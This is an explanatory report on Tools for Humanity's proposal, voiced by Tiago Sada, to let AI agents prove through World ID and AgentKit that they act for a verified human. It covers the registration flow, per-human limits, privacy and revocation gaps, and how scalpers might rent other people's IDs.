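# Tiago Sada on AI agents acting for verified humans through World ID

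## What Sada proposes and what World ID is

Tiago Sada proposes letting people give an AI agent proof that it acts for a real human. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as browsing a shop or booking a table. Many websites now try to block all automated visitors. With this proof, websites could admit agents that represent real people and refuse the rest.

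Sada is chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID. A World ID is a credential that a person holds on a phone and uses to give websites and apps proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account or request belongs to a real person who counts only once. The World ID project started as Worldcoin in July 2023 and is now called World. Its term for proof of personhood is "proof of human".

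Sada's argument is also a sales pitch, because Tools for Humanity gains if websites come to distrust agents that carry no proof of a verified human behind them. TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* noted in 2025 that the company could charge the platforms that use World ID. Three years after the project's launch, World was winding down the cryptocurrency rewards behind its early growth and betting on paid verification for enterprises, consumer apps and AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and chairs it. He also co-founded OpenAI and, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is its chief executive. OpenAI makes some of the agents that would need the proof, and it could become a customer too. Quartz wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI was reportedly considering a social network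 closed to bots, which might check its members with World's device or Apple's Face ID.

### How World ID works for a person

Getting the strongest kind of World ID starts with a visit to an Orb, a white sphere that photographs a person's face and irises (Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026). In March 2025, a TIME reporter downloaded an app, showed the Orb a QR code and looked into the lens. About a minute later, the reporter had a World ID and some of the project's cryptocurrency on their phone. The usual reward was then worth about $42.

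During that minute, a neural network used readings from an infrared camera, a thermometer and other sensors to confirm that a living human stood in front of the device. A telephoto lens captured the iris, and software turned the image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 binary digits. The system compared this code with those of everyone already enrolled, using a technique that works on encrypted data. A match meant that the person already had a World ID and could not get a second. For later comparisons, the Orb made several derived codes, none of which can be used alone to recover the original. It encrypted them, sent each to a different server and deleted its own copy of the data.

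A person can later delete the iris code on the phone, but the derived codes stay on the servers. Damien Kieran, then the company's chief privacy officer, told TIME that the company keeps them because someone suspended by a platform could otherwise delete everything, enrol again and return as a new person. A German data protection regulator rejected this reasoning and ordered the company to let European users delete everything. The company appealed, and in 2025 the regulator was reassessing its decision. The dispute matters for the agent proposal because if people could enrol twice, they could escape a ban on themselves and their agents by enrolling again.

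When a website requests proof, the person responds through the app, which uses the phone's camera to check them against the encrypted record from the Orb, as Nusca describes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026). The site then receives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the request comes from someone with a valid World ID and reveals nothing else, such as their name, address or date of birth. In *How World ID Is Redefining Internet Identity*, an April 2026 episode of Pantera Capital's podcast, World ID's director of product, Tawanda Mahere, described the proof as covering only whether the person is real and whether they are unique.

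The proof comes with an identifier that differs from app to app. A site sees the same identifier whenever a person returns, so it can recognise someone it has banned even if they open a new account. Two sites that compare records find no identifier in common. Alex Blania, the company's chief executive and another co-founder, told an IAPP conference in 2025 that people stay anonymous "even between platforms".

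Unlike the face unlock on an ordinary phone, World ID checks that each person is unique. Mahere pointed out that Face ID compares a face with the one stored on the phone, so one person with a thousand phones can pass the check a thousand times and look like a thousand users to a website. The company says the Orb compares each newcomer with everyone already registered. The whole scheme depends on how well that comparison works.

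People who have not visited an Orb can still get a weaker form of verification. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, from April 2026, lists three ways to enrol: a selfie, a government identity document and the Orb. Each company that uses World ID decides which it requires. On the Pantera podcast, Sada called the Orb "the gold standard" and said the selfie gives only light assurance that an account belongs to a human.

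The names have since changed. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, from October 2026, reports that Proof of Human still requires an Orb and shows that someone is a unique person. Proof of Presence relies on a quick check with the phone. Proof of Attributes uses a government credential to confirm a detail such as age or nationality without revealing who the person is. The difference matters a good deal for agents because anyone who could collect many credentials could send out many agents and pass each one off as somebody else's.

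### What Sada has said about agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, its first agent able to use a web browser on its own, and some websites blocked it by default. Within days, Sada told the press that delegating proof of personhood to an agent, and letting it act on one's behalf, was "super important". A person delegates by letting an agent present proof that it represents them. World had no product for this yet, and ID Tech's *World Mulls Digital ID System for AI Agents* (2025) described the project as considering one. World had published a blog post on agents and proof of human in early January, before Operator's release, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI launches new AI agent Operator that can perform tasks independently* mentions.

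Sada gave two reasons for website owners to accept agents. First, Sada said that for certain apps it makes no difference whether a person or that person's agent is using them, because the owner only needs to know that "there is a person endorsing that interaction". Second, agents can increase revenue. The owner of a delivery app will be happy to have agents if the orders they place for users raise sales.

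These are modest claims. The first covers "certain apps" and leaves out places such as dating sites, where an agent is no substitute for the person. The second holds only where agents bring in sales that the business would not otherwise have made, and Sada offered a hypothetical case for it but gave no figures. Operator had launched with DoorDash, Instacart and Uber as partners, so some of the delivery businesses Sada had in mind were already working with an agent without World ID.

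Agents seem to have been a minor theme for the rest of 2025. World launched in the United States on 30 April, at a San Francisco event titled "At Last", and put Orbs in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville and San Francisco. Weiss (2025), in *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*, reported the launch without mentioning agents. A photo caption in News Hub Asia lists the event's themes as proof of personhood at global scale, the protection of human identity and access to a financial system. TIME's long article on the launch does discuss agents, mainly as the reason people will need to prove they are human. In it, Blania described "very smart and competent systems" moving through the internet with goals of their own, and people no longer knowing what they were dealing with. In November Sada gave a 19-minute interview at the New York Stock Exchange, theCUBE's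 *Tiago Sada, Tools for Humanity* (2025). The published list of topics includes dating, government services and the challenges posed by AI, but not agents.

In March 2026, World released AgentKit, a toolkit developers can use to let people delegate a World ID to an agent and let websites check the delegation. It was in beta, and consumers needed an Orb scan to use it. Sada compared the delegation to giving the agent "power of attorney", the legal authority to act in another person's name, which a technical credential cannot confer by itself. *World launches AgentKit to verify humans behind AI shopping agents* (Çıtak, 2026) also reports a narrower, more careful statement from the same interview, that the World ID badge shows "a real and a unique human" and that websites can still block users they suspect of bad faith. On this account, the badge does not show whether the person is honest or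 whether the agent is any good.

Sada made his broadest remarks on the Pantera podcast on 17 April 2026, the day World announced a group of new partners. The setting was friendly, as Pantera is an investment firm that led a $52.5 million purchase of World's token three months later, Torpey reports. "Bots and agents are amazing," Sada said, and they would do things that had been impossible before. He predicted that the internet would go from a majority of people with a few bots to "a majority of bots with a few people", which he did not think was necessarily bad. His concern was that so much automated activity could drown out humans where it matters that one is dealing with a person, such as in political discussion, dating, buying concert tickets or making a large wire transfer.

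This forecast is hard to test because Sada gave no date beyond "very soon, if not already" and did not separate agents, bots and AI-generated content, so the majority could be of accounts, visits or posts. If bots outnumber people, the proposal's case for verifying who is human is stronger, but whether sites should let bots in is a separate question. Sada's part of the podcast does not mention delegation, but two colleagues made the case for letting bots in. Andy Wang, head of network at Tools for Humanity, argued that sites can no longer block all bots by default because some bring business. Mahere described an agent that books flights under $1,000 by itself and asks its owner to approve anything more expensive.

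Sada also described World ID to Axios as more like a replacement for the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep software out, than a traditional identity system. That description fits the badge for people but fits delegation less well, because delegation is meant to let some software through.

By October 2026 Sada was talking mostly about trust in the Orb. Nusca reports that Sada compared the public reaction to the Orb with the early reaction to Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, and said that everything is "open source and auditable". That month's statements about agents came from World as a company. According to EconoTimes's summary of a 2 October post, World wrote that websites may block agents that cannot show a person behind a request, which inconveniences the user and may lose the site a sale. World's example was Amazon, which had blocked Meta's agent Muse shortly after Muse came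 out. Later that month World included AgentKit, under the name World ID for Agents, in a package for banks and financial firms. Abrams observed in *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) that World named several design partners but no bank that was using the product.

Sada holds that sites should admit agents that can prove they have a human principal, a person on whose behalf they act. In January 2025, Sada described a website that had so far admitted only visitors it took to be human and would now also admit agents representing a real human. Sada does not say in any of these statements that every agent should carry such proof or that a law should require it. A site could continue to admit other agents on other grounds, such as a contract with the company that makes them.

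World goes further in its October post, which presents agents without proof as likely to be blocked. TIME reported that the Orb's creators expect something similar for people, who might be refused entry to parts of the internet without a digital passport. If enough large sites refused entry this way, an optional proof would become compulsory in practice. The number of people shut out would depend on how many hold a World ID.

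### How many people have one

World had verified a little over 10 million people in January 2025 and about 12 million at the time of the US launch. Tools for Humanity was then aiming for 50 million by the end of that year, although Blania admitted to TIME that the pace was well behind schedule. In April 2026, World still had only 17.9 million verified people.

Axios gives that number as the total of people who have signed up for World ID, but Sada's breakdown on the Pantera podcast shows that it covers only those who used an Orb. Almost 40 million people had joined at some level, roughly 18 million of them by Orb. Both numbers fall short of the 50 million goal, and the smaller one is the fair comparison because the 12 million of spring 2025 were Orb scans. By that measure, World had reached 36% of its goal and was adding about six million people a year. In June 2026 the Ukrainian news site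 InternetUA still used the April figure in *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a report that Tools for Humanity was laying off staff. The report compared the figure with an older goal of one billion people, of which 18 million is less than 2%.

Sada plans to speed up growth by making Orbs easier to find. New ones work without an attendant, "like an ATM", in a coffee shop or a mall. Sada told Axios that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within five to ten minutes of one. The selfie check is meant to bring in people who may use an Orb later.

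Personal agents have spread much faster than World ID. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and in early December opened them to those paying $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts users connect. World used Dots as an example in its October post, but it has announced no partnership with OpenAI. CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent within a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). World ID had roughly 1.1 million users in North America in March, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Axios repeats. Unless enrolment jumped over the summer, about nine in ten of those Muse users have no World ID to delegate,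 even if every World ID holder is among them.

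## How a person delegates a World ID to an agent

World launched the AgentKit beta on 17 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. World calls an agent linked to a person's World ID a "human-backed agent". *World AgentKit*, a guide by Exa, which sells web search to software, describes the process for a simple case in which a person's agent requests a free search.

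### Registering the agent

The agent first needs a cryptographic wallet, which has a public address and a private key. Software that holds the private key can sign messages, and anyone who knows the address can check that a signature came from that wallet.

Each wallet needs to be registered only once. The person, or a developer helping them, runs a short command that includes the wallet's address. The command displays a QR code, according to Pico's *Human-Verified Agent Email* (2026), which describes adding AgentKit to AgentLair, an email service for agents. The person scans the code with World App and approves the link on the phone. A relay server then sends the link to a public registry called AgentBook, according to Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*. AgentBook is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, that pairs each wallet address with an anonymous identifier for a person.

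Sources differ on which blockchain holds the AgentBook registry. At launch, Pico wrote that it was on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. Exa and Browserbase, a company that rents out web browsers for agents to control, put it on World Chain, World's own blockchain. Later in 2026, two teams at a programming contest in Lisbon also connected to AgentBook on World Chain. One team's project is a hotel-booking service (ETHGlobal's *BookerBob*, 2026), and the other's sets up legal companies for agents to operate (ETHGlobal's *Novi Corpus*, 2026). World Chain is therefore the better answer for the current product. Emelia lists World Chain as a supported network from the start, so Pico may have used a second copy of the registry.

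Browserbase requires the person to have visited an Orb. Dominik Clemente, a research engineer at the World Foundation, told DL Research a week after the launch that future versions would accept other evidence, such as a passport with a readable chip (*World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*). Another alternative, World's selfie check, was still marked "Coming soon" in World App when the BookerBob team tried it for its website.

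### Asking for a free search

The agent sends Exa a query without an API key, the password that normally identifies a customer's software. Exa's server responds with the error code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and a challenge, which is a short text for the agent to sign. The text contains Exa's web address, the time and a nonce (a string meant for a single use) so that nobody can copy an old signature and reuse it.

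The agent signs the text with its private key and sends the query again with the signature attached. Exa checks that the signature matches the wallet, then looks the wallet up in AgentBook, which returns the person's anonymous identifier, called a humanId. Exa then checks how many free requests that person has made that month. If the person has any left, the agent gets its search results.

Exa allows each person 100 free requests a month. This per-human limit covers all of a person's agents together, so registering a second agent does not add another 100. Exa counts searches and page retrievals separately, which suggests that a person can make 100 of each. An unregistered agent, or one whose person has used up the allowance, gets the ordinary 402 response and can still pay.

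Each site also decides how long a signature stays valid, and developers can easily set this limit wrong. The BookerBob team mistook milliseconds for seconds and for a while gave agents 0.3 seconds to respond. Pico's published code sets the limit to 300 without naming a unit. If the beta also counted in milliseconds, AgentLair had the same problem.

### Payment, proof or both

The exchange with Exa follows x402, a payment protocol for AI agents that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Under x402, a site responds to a request with a price, and the agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request. AgentKit adds its challenge to the response that contains the price.

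Exa takes payment in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The payment can go through the Base blockchain or, according to a newer version of Exa's guide *What is AgentKit?*, through the Solana blockchain. The identity check is free and uses World Chain either way.

Clemente argued that x402 handles payment well but gives a site no information about who operates the agent. In a ticket sale, for example, someone with enough money could send a thousand agents to buy every seat. A per-human limit would stop this, while a price only makes it more expensive. Clemente expects sales like these to need both payment and proof of a human behind the agent.

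According to AlexaBlockchain, a site can ask an agent for payment, proof that a verified human is behind it, or both. Early users of AgentKit have combined these in different ways. Exa accepts either. AgentLair gives each verified person three free emails, then charges their agents one cent per email, the same price other agents pay after passing its ordinary free limit. Browserbase charges everyone who comes through x402 but gives those who add proof a better browser, called "Verified". BookerBob charges every guest the same nightly rate but lets some human-backed agents leave a deposit and pay later, while anonymous agents must pay in advance.

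These services use proof to decide whether an agent gets a discount, an upgrade or easier terms. None of them refuses an agent for lacking it, which is milder than the admit-or-refuse policy Sada described in January 2025.

The proof may also never reach the party that most needs it. Browserbase checks it before opening a browser, and the websites the agent then visits can see that the browser is a Verified one but cannot see the wallet or the World ID. Pico wanted people who receive an agent's email to know that a human had authorised it, but the published code uses the check only to decide whether the sender pays and adds nothing to the message. A website owner who wants to know whether a person is behind an agent must either check the proof directly or trust an intermediary such as Browserbase to check it.

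### One identifier for every site

An ordinary World ID proof protects a person by giving each site a different identifier, but AgentKit appears to give up this protection. In Pico's code, a site looks up a person by sending AgentBook the wallet's address and a blockchain's ID number. The site does not send its own name, so AgentBook cannot give each site a different identifier. Every site that looks up the same wallet should therefore get the same humanId. This is an inference from how the lookup works, as neither Exa nor Browserbase discusses the point.

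Using a separate wallet for each site would not help. AgentBook has to return the same humanId for all of a person's wallets, because otherwise two agents acting for the same person could each claim 100 free searches. The registry is also public, so even someone who doesn't run a website could probably work out which wallets belong to the same person.

The humanId hides the person's name, but it works like a pseudonym that the person cannot change from one site to the next. If an agent searches for medical information on Exa and later buys a hat from a shop that also checks AgentBook, Exa may not know the person's name, but the shop has a delivery address, and the two companies could put a name to the searches by comparing records. Clemente nevertheless called AgentKit "fully privacy-preserving and anonymous". An agent that goes through Browserbase exposes less, because it never shows its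 wallet to the sites it visits.

World could in principle enforce per-human limits without this drawback by using the site-specific identifiers of an ordinary World ID proof. But the person would probably have to approve each new site on their phone, whereas a single registration now works everywhere.

### Releases since March

World released World ID 4.0 in April with integrations for Browserbase and Exa, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Axios reported that World also published the code so any app can build in World ID. DL Research had described AgentKit 1.0 as tied to this upgrade, and Clemente said AgentKit would benefit from it.

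In June, World made AgentKit easier to use with existing agents. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* names Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Hermes and OpenClaw as examples. The first three are mainly tools for programmers. Users connect their World ID through a service called ToolRouter, generate an API key and give it to the agent. This looks simpler than registering a wallet with a command, although someone could steal the API key.

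World demonstrated the system by selling 500 hats that read "Human in the Loop". Agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount and placed the order on Shopify, with a limit of one hat per verified person. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500. The sale showed that agents can complete a purchase this way. However, it is weak evidence of how well the limit would work against determined resellers, because World organised the sale and hats are a low-stakes product.

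It is unclear whether version 1.0 ever came out. Unchained gives no version number for the June release.

### What the proof shows

A website might want to know whether there is a human behind an agent, whether that human is counted only once, and whether the human authorised what the agent is doing. AgentKit helps with the first two. A successful lookup shows that someone with a World ID approved this wallet at some point, and that any other wallet the same person approved leads to the same identifier. When Sada described the badge in March, he covered the same two facts.

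The proof does not show that the person authorised a particular action. In Exa's example, the text the agent signs leaves out the search query, so the signature would be valid for any other search. The person may have registered the wallet months ago and may not know the agent is running today.

A site also can't learn from the lookup what the agent may do, such as how much it can spend or which tasks the person has given it. Developers who want such limits have to add them. Novi Corpus keeps an agent's money in an account with a spending cap and a list of approved recipients. A community plugin for OpenClaw pauses chosen tools until a person supplies proof through World, as described in ClawHub's *World AgentKit-backed HITL approvals for OpenClaw protected tools*.

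A site also cannot learn from the signature which AI model is running, or whether one is running at all. Exa's guide demonstrates the exchange with commands that a person could type. On Moltbook, an early platform for agents, some people ran large networks of bots while others pretended to be bots. Clemente says this problem influenced AgentKit's design. AgentKit could link a network of registered bots to its owner, but it could not expose a person posing as a bot.

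The signature shows only that the sender has the wallet's private key. Anyone who stole or borrowed the key could sign in the agent's place, and AgentBook would return the original person's humanId. A thief could then use up that person's free requests, and a site that banned the humanId for abuse would block the victim's other agents too. Pico lists the agent's behaviour as something AgentKit does not cover and treats reputation as a separate problem.

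### Withdrawing a delegation

Canceling a registration would limit the harm from a stolen key, but the Novi Corpus team reports that AgentBook "has no revoke function" and that registration is permanent. The team called AgentKit's basic functions directly, and World gave the project a first prize for its use of World ID. Still, this is one outside team's account of the contract, and World could add a way to revoke registrations later.

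Other sources fit the team's account. Exa explains how to register a wallet but not how to remove one. Browserbase warns that ending a browser session does not unregister the wallet. Hex's *agent_world*, a summary of a code library for websites that use AgentBook, lists tools for registering and looking up wallets but none for removing them. Unchained mentions "identity-based controls" that users keep but does not explain them.

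Clemente said that World ID 4.0 would let people replace their keys and recover their accounts. Those features protect the person's own World ID, but an agent's wallet has a separate key. Replacing the person's key would not obviously cancel a wallet that AgentBook already lists.

For now, a person who wants to stop an agent can delete its private key, which works only if nobody else has a copy. A website can refuse a particular wallet, but the person would have to ask every site that accepts it. Even a working revocation function might not take effect at once, because Browserbase checks the proof only when a session starts and leaves the browser Verified until the session ends. Novi Corpus lets the responsible human freeze the agent's account and take back the money, but other sites that look up the agent's wallet will still find it linked to a verified human.

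## How websites could tell wanted agents from abusive bots

A food delivery service has good reasons to block automated visitors. Bots can copy its data, fill its forms with junk and send enough traffic to knock it offline. PYMNTS reported that World gave these reasons when it launched AgentKit. But blocking all automated visitors also turns away an agent trying to buy lunch for a customer, and the service loses the kind of sale Sada talked about in January 2025. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, wrote that platforms had not worked out how to admit useful agents without also admitting abusive ones. Snow cites a Bain forecast that agents might account for a quarter of American online shopping by 2030.

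### Counting people instead of detecting machines

Better bot detection would not solve the delivery service's problem, because even a perfect detector would classify both the scraper and the agent buying lunch as software. Sada's colleague Mahere told the Pantera Capital podcast that telling a human from a bot is "really, really tough" and gets harder as AI improves. Sada said executives were privately worried about how to protect the internet "without doing incredibly creepy things".

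Verifying people avoids this contest, because behaving like a person doesn't help software forge a cryptographic proof. The difficult check happens once, at the Orb, so a website doesn't have to repeat it at every visit. According to EconoTimes, World also argued in October 2026 that limits per person become more useful because the number of agents can keep growing while the number of people is finite.

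However, a scraper that belongs to a verified person carries the same proof as an agent buying lunch, so the proof does not identify good agents. It does let a site cap the total that one person's agents take, and refuse all of them if one misbehaves. Andy Wang said on the podcast that a site could restrict an offender this way without affecting other people's agents. The site could also keep a reputation score for each person.

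Counting agents by person works best against abuse that depends on having many accounts. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, 1.6 million agents registered within days, and Snow reports that nobody could say how many people were behind them. Counting by person would have shown how many there were. The method does much less against a single fraudulent order, because the site learns about the fraud only afterwards and can then only refuse the next order.

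### A worked example

Suppose a service gives each user five free requests, and one operator runs 10,000 agents, each with its own wallet. (The numbers here and in the ticket example below are illustrative.) If the service treats each wallet as a user, the operator gets 50,000 free requests and can create more wallets for free to get more. If the service sets the limit per human, all 10,000 agents share five requests, and the service doesn't need to work out which wallets are fake. World ID offers this defence against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many users.

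Exa, a search company, follows this logic in offering 100 free requests a month. Wang explained on the podcast that coding agents increasingly choose which tools to use, and an agent that has to wait for its owner to open an account may go to a competitor. A free plan with no sign-up avoids this delay but is easy to abuse unless the company can count the people behind the requests.

In January 2025 ID Tech described a limit on how many agents each verified person could have. Exa instead lets a person register any number of agents and limits their combined use. Exa's rule seems better, since one fast agent can make as many requests as a hundred slow ones.

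### Renting other people's World IDs

An operator who has used up one allowance could borrow someone else's World ID, but this is hardly worth the trouble for five free requests. At the email service AgentLair, for example, it would save three cents.

With concert tickets, a reseller could profit by renting other people's World IDs. Suppose each person may buy four tickets, which resell for a total profit of $600. If people will lend their World ID for $50, the reseller keeps $550 per lender, or $55,000 from 100 lenders. Renting is profitable whenever the profit from one person's allowance is higher than the rent. Cutting the limit to one ticket would lower the profit per lender to $150, and the reseller would still make $100 after rent.

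The limit still makes scalping harder, because the reseller has to find 100 willing people instead of just starting 100 programs. But a reseller who expects enough profit will find them.

AgentKit may also make lending easy. Judging by how registration works, a lender would only have to scan a QR code sent by the reseller and approve the link. The reseller's wallet would then carry the lender's identifier, and the lender would keep the phone. If registration is permanent, as the Novi Corpus team reported, one payment to the lender could cover later sales at every site that accepts AgentKit. The lender gives up their own allowance and risks a ban, which would deter a keen concertgoer more than somebody who never buys tickets.

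There is little evidence of an actual trade. Gizmodo's *Jared Leto and Sam Altman Say They Can Thwart Ticket Scalper Bots* mentions "a black market for user data" in passing as one of World's past troubles, but it gives no prices or volumes and doesn't explain whether buyers could use the data to impersonate someone.

World's main protection is the phone's camera check, which should stop someone who has only stolen a phone but does not stop a lender who looks into the camera willingly. A fresh check at the moment of purchase would be a stronger defence, because the reseller would need all 100 lenders to respond when the tickets went on sale. Mahere described such a check for large purchases and called it "human continuity". It would make agents less convenient, since they could no longer buy tickets while their owners slept.

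### Why a booking fee may not stop scalpers

A website could charge agents instead of checking who is behind them. Wang argued that this fails for scarce goods, such as a table at a popular restaurant. A diner won't pay $10 just to make a reservation, but a reseller will pay $10, or even $50, if somebody will buy the table for more. A fee low enough for diners therefore won't deter resellers. Clemente made the same case for tickets and also told DL Research that some products will stay free and rely on proof of personhood alone.

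The argument is right about small fees, but a large enough fee would stop resellers. They profit from the gap between what the restaurant charges and what the keenest diner would pay. If the restaurant auctioned its tables, the gap would mostly disappear, and so would the resellers. The tables would then go to the people willing to pay most, but Wang wants to put everybody "on the same playing field". So the case for proof over payment is mainly about fairness, and it applies to things a seller deliberately offers below the market price.

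Exa can sell a million paid searches to one customer without leaving anyone else short, so it needs a per-human limit only for its free searches.

### The San Francisco concert

World ran its best-known test of a per-human limit at a free "Humans Only" concert at the Midway in San Francisco on 17 April 2026. Tools for Humanity says it blocked 100,000 automated requests and that 1,000 people got tickets for themselves and a guest, according to Stereogum's *Thirty Seconds To Mars Ask Fans To Scan Their Eyeballs*.

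The test did not involve delegated agents, at least in the procedure that fans received. According to Funcheap's *11a RSVPs Open* (2026), a person downloaded World App, visited an Orb, copied an access code from the app and entered it on the ticketing site TIXR. These steps included no separate route for an agent working for a real fan. If any such agents tried to get in, their requests could be among the 100,000 that the company counts as a success. The concert therefore tested whether a site can admit verified people, but not whether it can tell a wanted agent from an abusive one.

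The number of blocked requests is also a poor measure of the number of bots, because one program can send thousands of requests. Tools for Humanity supplied the figure, and the press reports do not explain how the company classified requests as automated. There was no similar concert without World ID for comparison, and no count of how many tickets were later resold or transferred.

Resellers also had little time to organise. Ticketing opened at 11 a.m. and doors opened at 8 p.m., and anyone without a World ID had to get to an Orb that day. A reseller who wanted to rent World IDs would have had nine hours to find lenders aged 21 or over, for tickets with no face value. A stadium tour that goes on sale months ahead would give resellers far more time and much more to gain. Gizmodo called the concert "far from proof of concept".

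A harder test is due in 2027. The rock band Thirty Seconds to Mars will set aside some tickets in Munich, Berlin, Hanover, London and Manchester for buyers with a World ID. Gizmodo reports that these buyers get two tickets for the price of one. The offer rewards fans who verify, but it also makes a rented World ID more valuable. If the band published how many reserved and ordinary tickets turned up on resale sites, the tour would provide the comparison that the San Francisco concert lacked.

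### What sites using AgentKit have reported

The sale of 500 hats in June used delegated agents, and Unchained reports that creating extra agents did not make anyone eligible for extra hats. In *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, bykamo, a developer in Kyoto, describes buying one. After bykamo registered a wallet, World's discount service returned a code that cut the price from $100 to nothing, including delivery to Japan.

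The code ended in the same characters as the developer's anonymous identifier, so the developer inferred that the service calculates the code from the identifier. A person with ten agents would then get the same code for all of them. This would be a neat way to enforce the limit, but it would also give the shop part of an identifier that it could store with a delivery address.

The agent's role can be small. In this account, the plugin for the coding agent Claude Code failed to load properly, so the developer ran the plugin's scripts by hand and still got the hat.

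The businesses that use AgentKit every day have not reported comparable results. Exa explains its free allowance in detail but gives no figures for how many people have used it or how much abuse it has prevented. It also doesn't tell an agent how many free requests remain.

Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* is similar. Companies that sell bot protection recognise its Verified browser, so websites are presumably less likely to block it. An agent whose proof of personhood fails gets a standard browser instead, with no warning. Browserbase gives no success rates for the two browsers, which would be the most useful evidence on whether proof of personhood gets agents into more websites. It also mentions no limit on how many Verified browsers one person's agents can open. If there is none, a verified person with enough money could send thousands of agents to a site that cannot count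 them as one user.

Most of World's larger partners use World ID to check people. In April Axios listed Tinder, which marks profiles with a real person behind them, Zoom, which planned to use World ID against deepfakes on video calls, and DocuSign, which was testing it for signatures. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) lists the same three services as places where the July token sale would help World ID expand. The software companies Okta and Vercel were working on proof that a person had approved an agent's action. Wang mentioned only "early explorations" with Shopify.

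### Signatures that identify the company behind an agent

Websites can also sort agents by the company that operates them. The company publishes a public key, and its agents sign their requests with the matching private key, which the company keeps secret. A website uses the public key to check that a request came from that company. The Web Bot Auth working group is developing standards for this at the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The IETF draft *Web bot auth Glossary* collects the field's terms, with a focus on AI.

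Card networks are building their own schemes. In June 2026, Visa introduced an agent registry, a way to score agents, and a collaboration with OpenAI on secure payments, according to *The Agentic Commerce Frontier* (2026). A shop could use such a registry to refuse agents from unfamiliar companies.

Company signatures and per-human limits catch different kinds of abuse:

| Abuse | Company signature | Per-human limit |
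|---|---|---|
| A scraper pretends to be a well-known company's agent | Catches it | Misses it if a verified person runs the scraper and stays under the limit |
| One customer runs thousands of agents from a reputable company | Misses it unless the company limits its customers | Catches it |
| A faulty agent makes the same mistake for thousands of customers | Lets the site block the company's agents together | Leaves the site to block customers one at a time |
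| A reseller uses rented World IDs | Catches it only if the reseller's software is unsigned | Misses it |

A site worried about both impostors and hoarding would want to use signatures and World ID together. Signatures can cover far more people, however, because a company can sign for all its customers at once. Meta, for example, could cover more than 10 million Muse accounts without sending anybody to an Orb.

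Neither method helps if a site does not want a company's agent. Amazon could evidently recognise Muse well enough to block it, and may have done so because, for example, it did not want to lose direct contact with its shoppers. In that case, proof that a real person wanted to buy something would not have changed its decision.

### People without a World ID

About 18 million people had used an Orb by April 2026, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. If Orb users were no more likely than others to have an agent, a site that required Orb verification would turn away about 998 of every 1,000 agents. The real share would probably be lower, because early adopters may well have both an agent and Orb verification. But even in North America, most Muse users have no World ID, and a delivery service that refused their agents would lose far more orders than it gained.

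World's answer is partly to accept weaker evidence, such as a quick phone check or, in future versions of AgentKit, a passport. This makes it less certain that each person is counted only once. A phone check can show that somebody is present without showing that they are a new person. If one operator could pass it on 1,000 phones, the limit of five free requests in the earlier example would become 5,000. Passports are harder to get in bulk, but someone with two nationalities can hold two. A site that accepts both passports and Orb scans could also count the same person twice, unless World links the credentials. Such errors would be tolerable for free searches but would do more harm when the site is selling concert tickets.

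Sada also told the San Francisco Standard that "from a philosophical perspective, we think that World ID should be optional," and that fans with no Orb near them should still be able to buy tickets. Making the proof optional avoids shutting people out, but the site then has to decide how to treat visitors without it. If it treats them the same as verified visitors, an abuser can just leave the proof out.

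Exa deals with this by charging them, which works because any number of paying customers does it no harm. Charging doesn't solve the problem for a concert promoter, because scalpers are willing to pay. Thirty Seconds to Mars will instead reserve some tickets for verified fans and sell the rest in the usual way. If a promoter reserved 20% of the seats, the limit would protect those seats, except any that resellers bought with rented World IDs. Scalpers could still try to buy the other 80%. Reserving more seats would protect more of them but leave fewer for fans who have no World ID.

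## Who answers for what an agent does

If an agent backed by a World ID places hundreds of fake orders with a delivery service, the service can refuse every agent that the same person delegates from then on. Punishing the software would achieve nothing. Sada's proposal offers this form of accountability, which Wang also described on Pantera Capital's podcast. Clemente, the World Foundation engineer, told DL Research that without proof of human it becomes "extremely difficult" to reason about accountability.

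Such a ban is harder to escape than an ordinary one, because the person can't come back with a new email address. But it only prevents future fake orders. If the earlier ones cost the service $3,000 in wasted food, the ban doesn't recover that money.

The ban can also fall on the wrong person. An honest customer whose agent malfunctioned, or whose key was stolen, can't switch to a second World ID and depends on the service being willing to hear an appeal. If AgentKit gives every site the same identifier for a person, as its lookup suggests, services could also pool their lists of banned people. Pooling would deter abuse better, but a mistaken ban would harm the person much more.

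### The "power of attorney" test

Sada's comparison of delegation to a power of attorney and Pantera's summary of the podcast both suggest more than exclusion. The summary describes AgentKit as "keeping a verified human accountable for every action".

A power of attorney names the person who grants it, the person who will act for them, and the powers granted, such as selling a house or managing a bank account. Someone who buys the house knows who the seller is and whom to sue if the sale goes wrong.

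A delegated World ID gives the site an anonymous identifier for the person and a wallet address for the agent, but it sets no limits on what the agent may do. The agent also cannot be given power of attorney, because the law does not treat software as a person who can hold powers or be sued. Whether a customer must pay for what an agent ordered depends on contract law and the site's terms, not on the credential.

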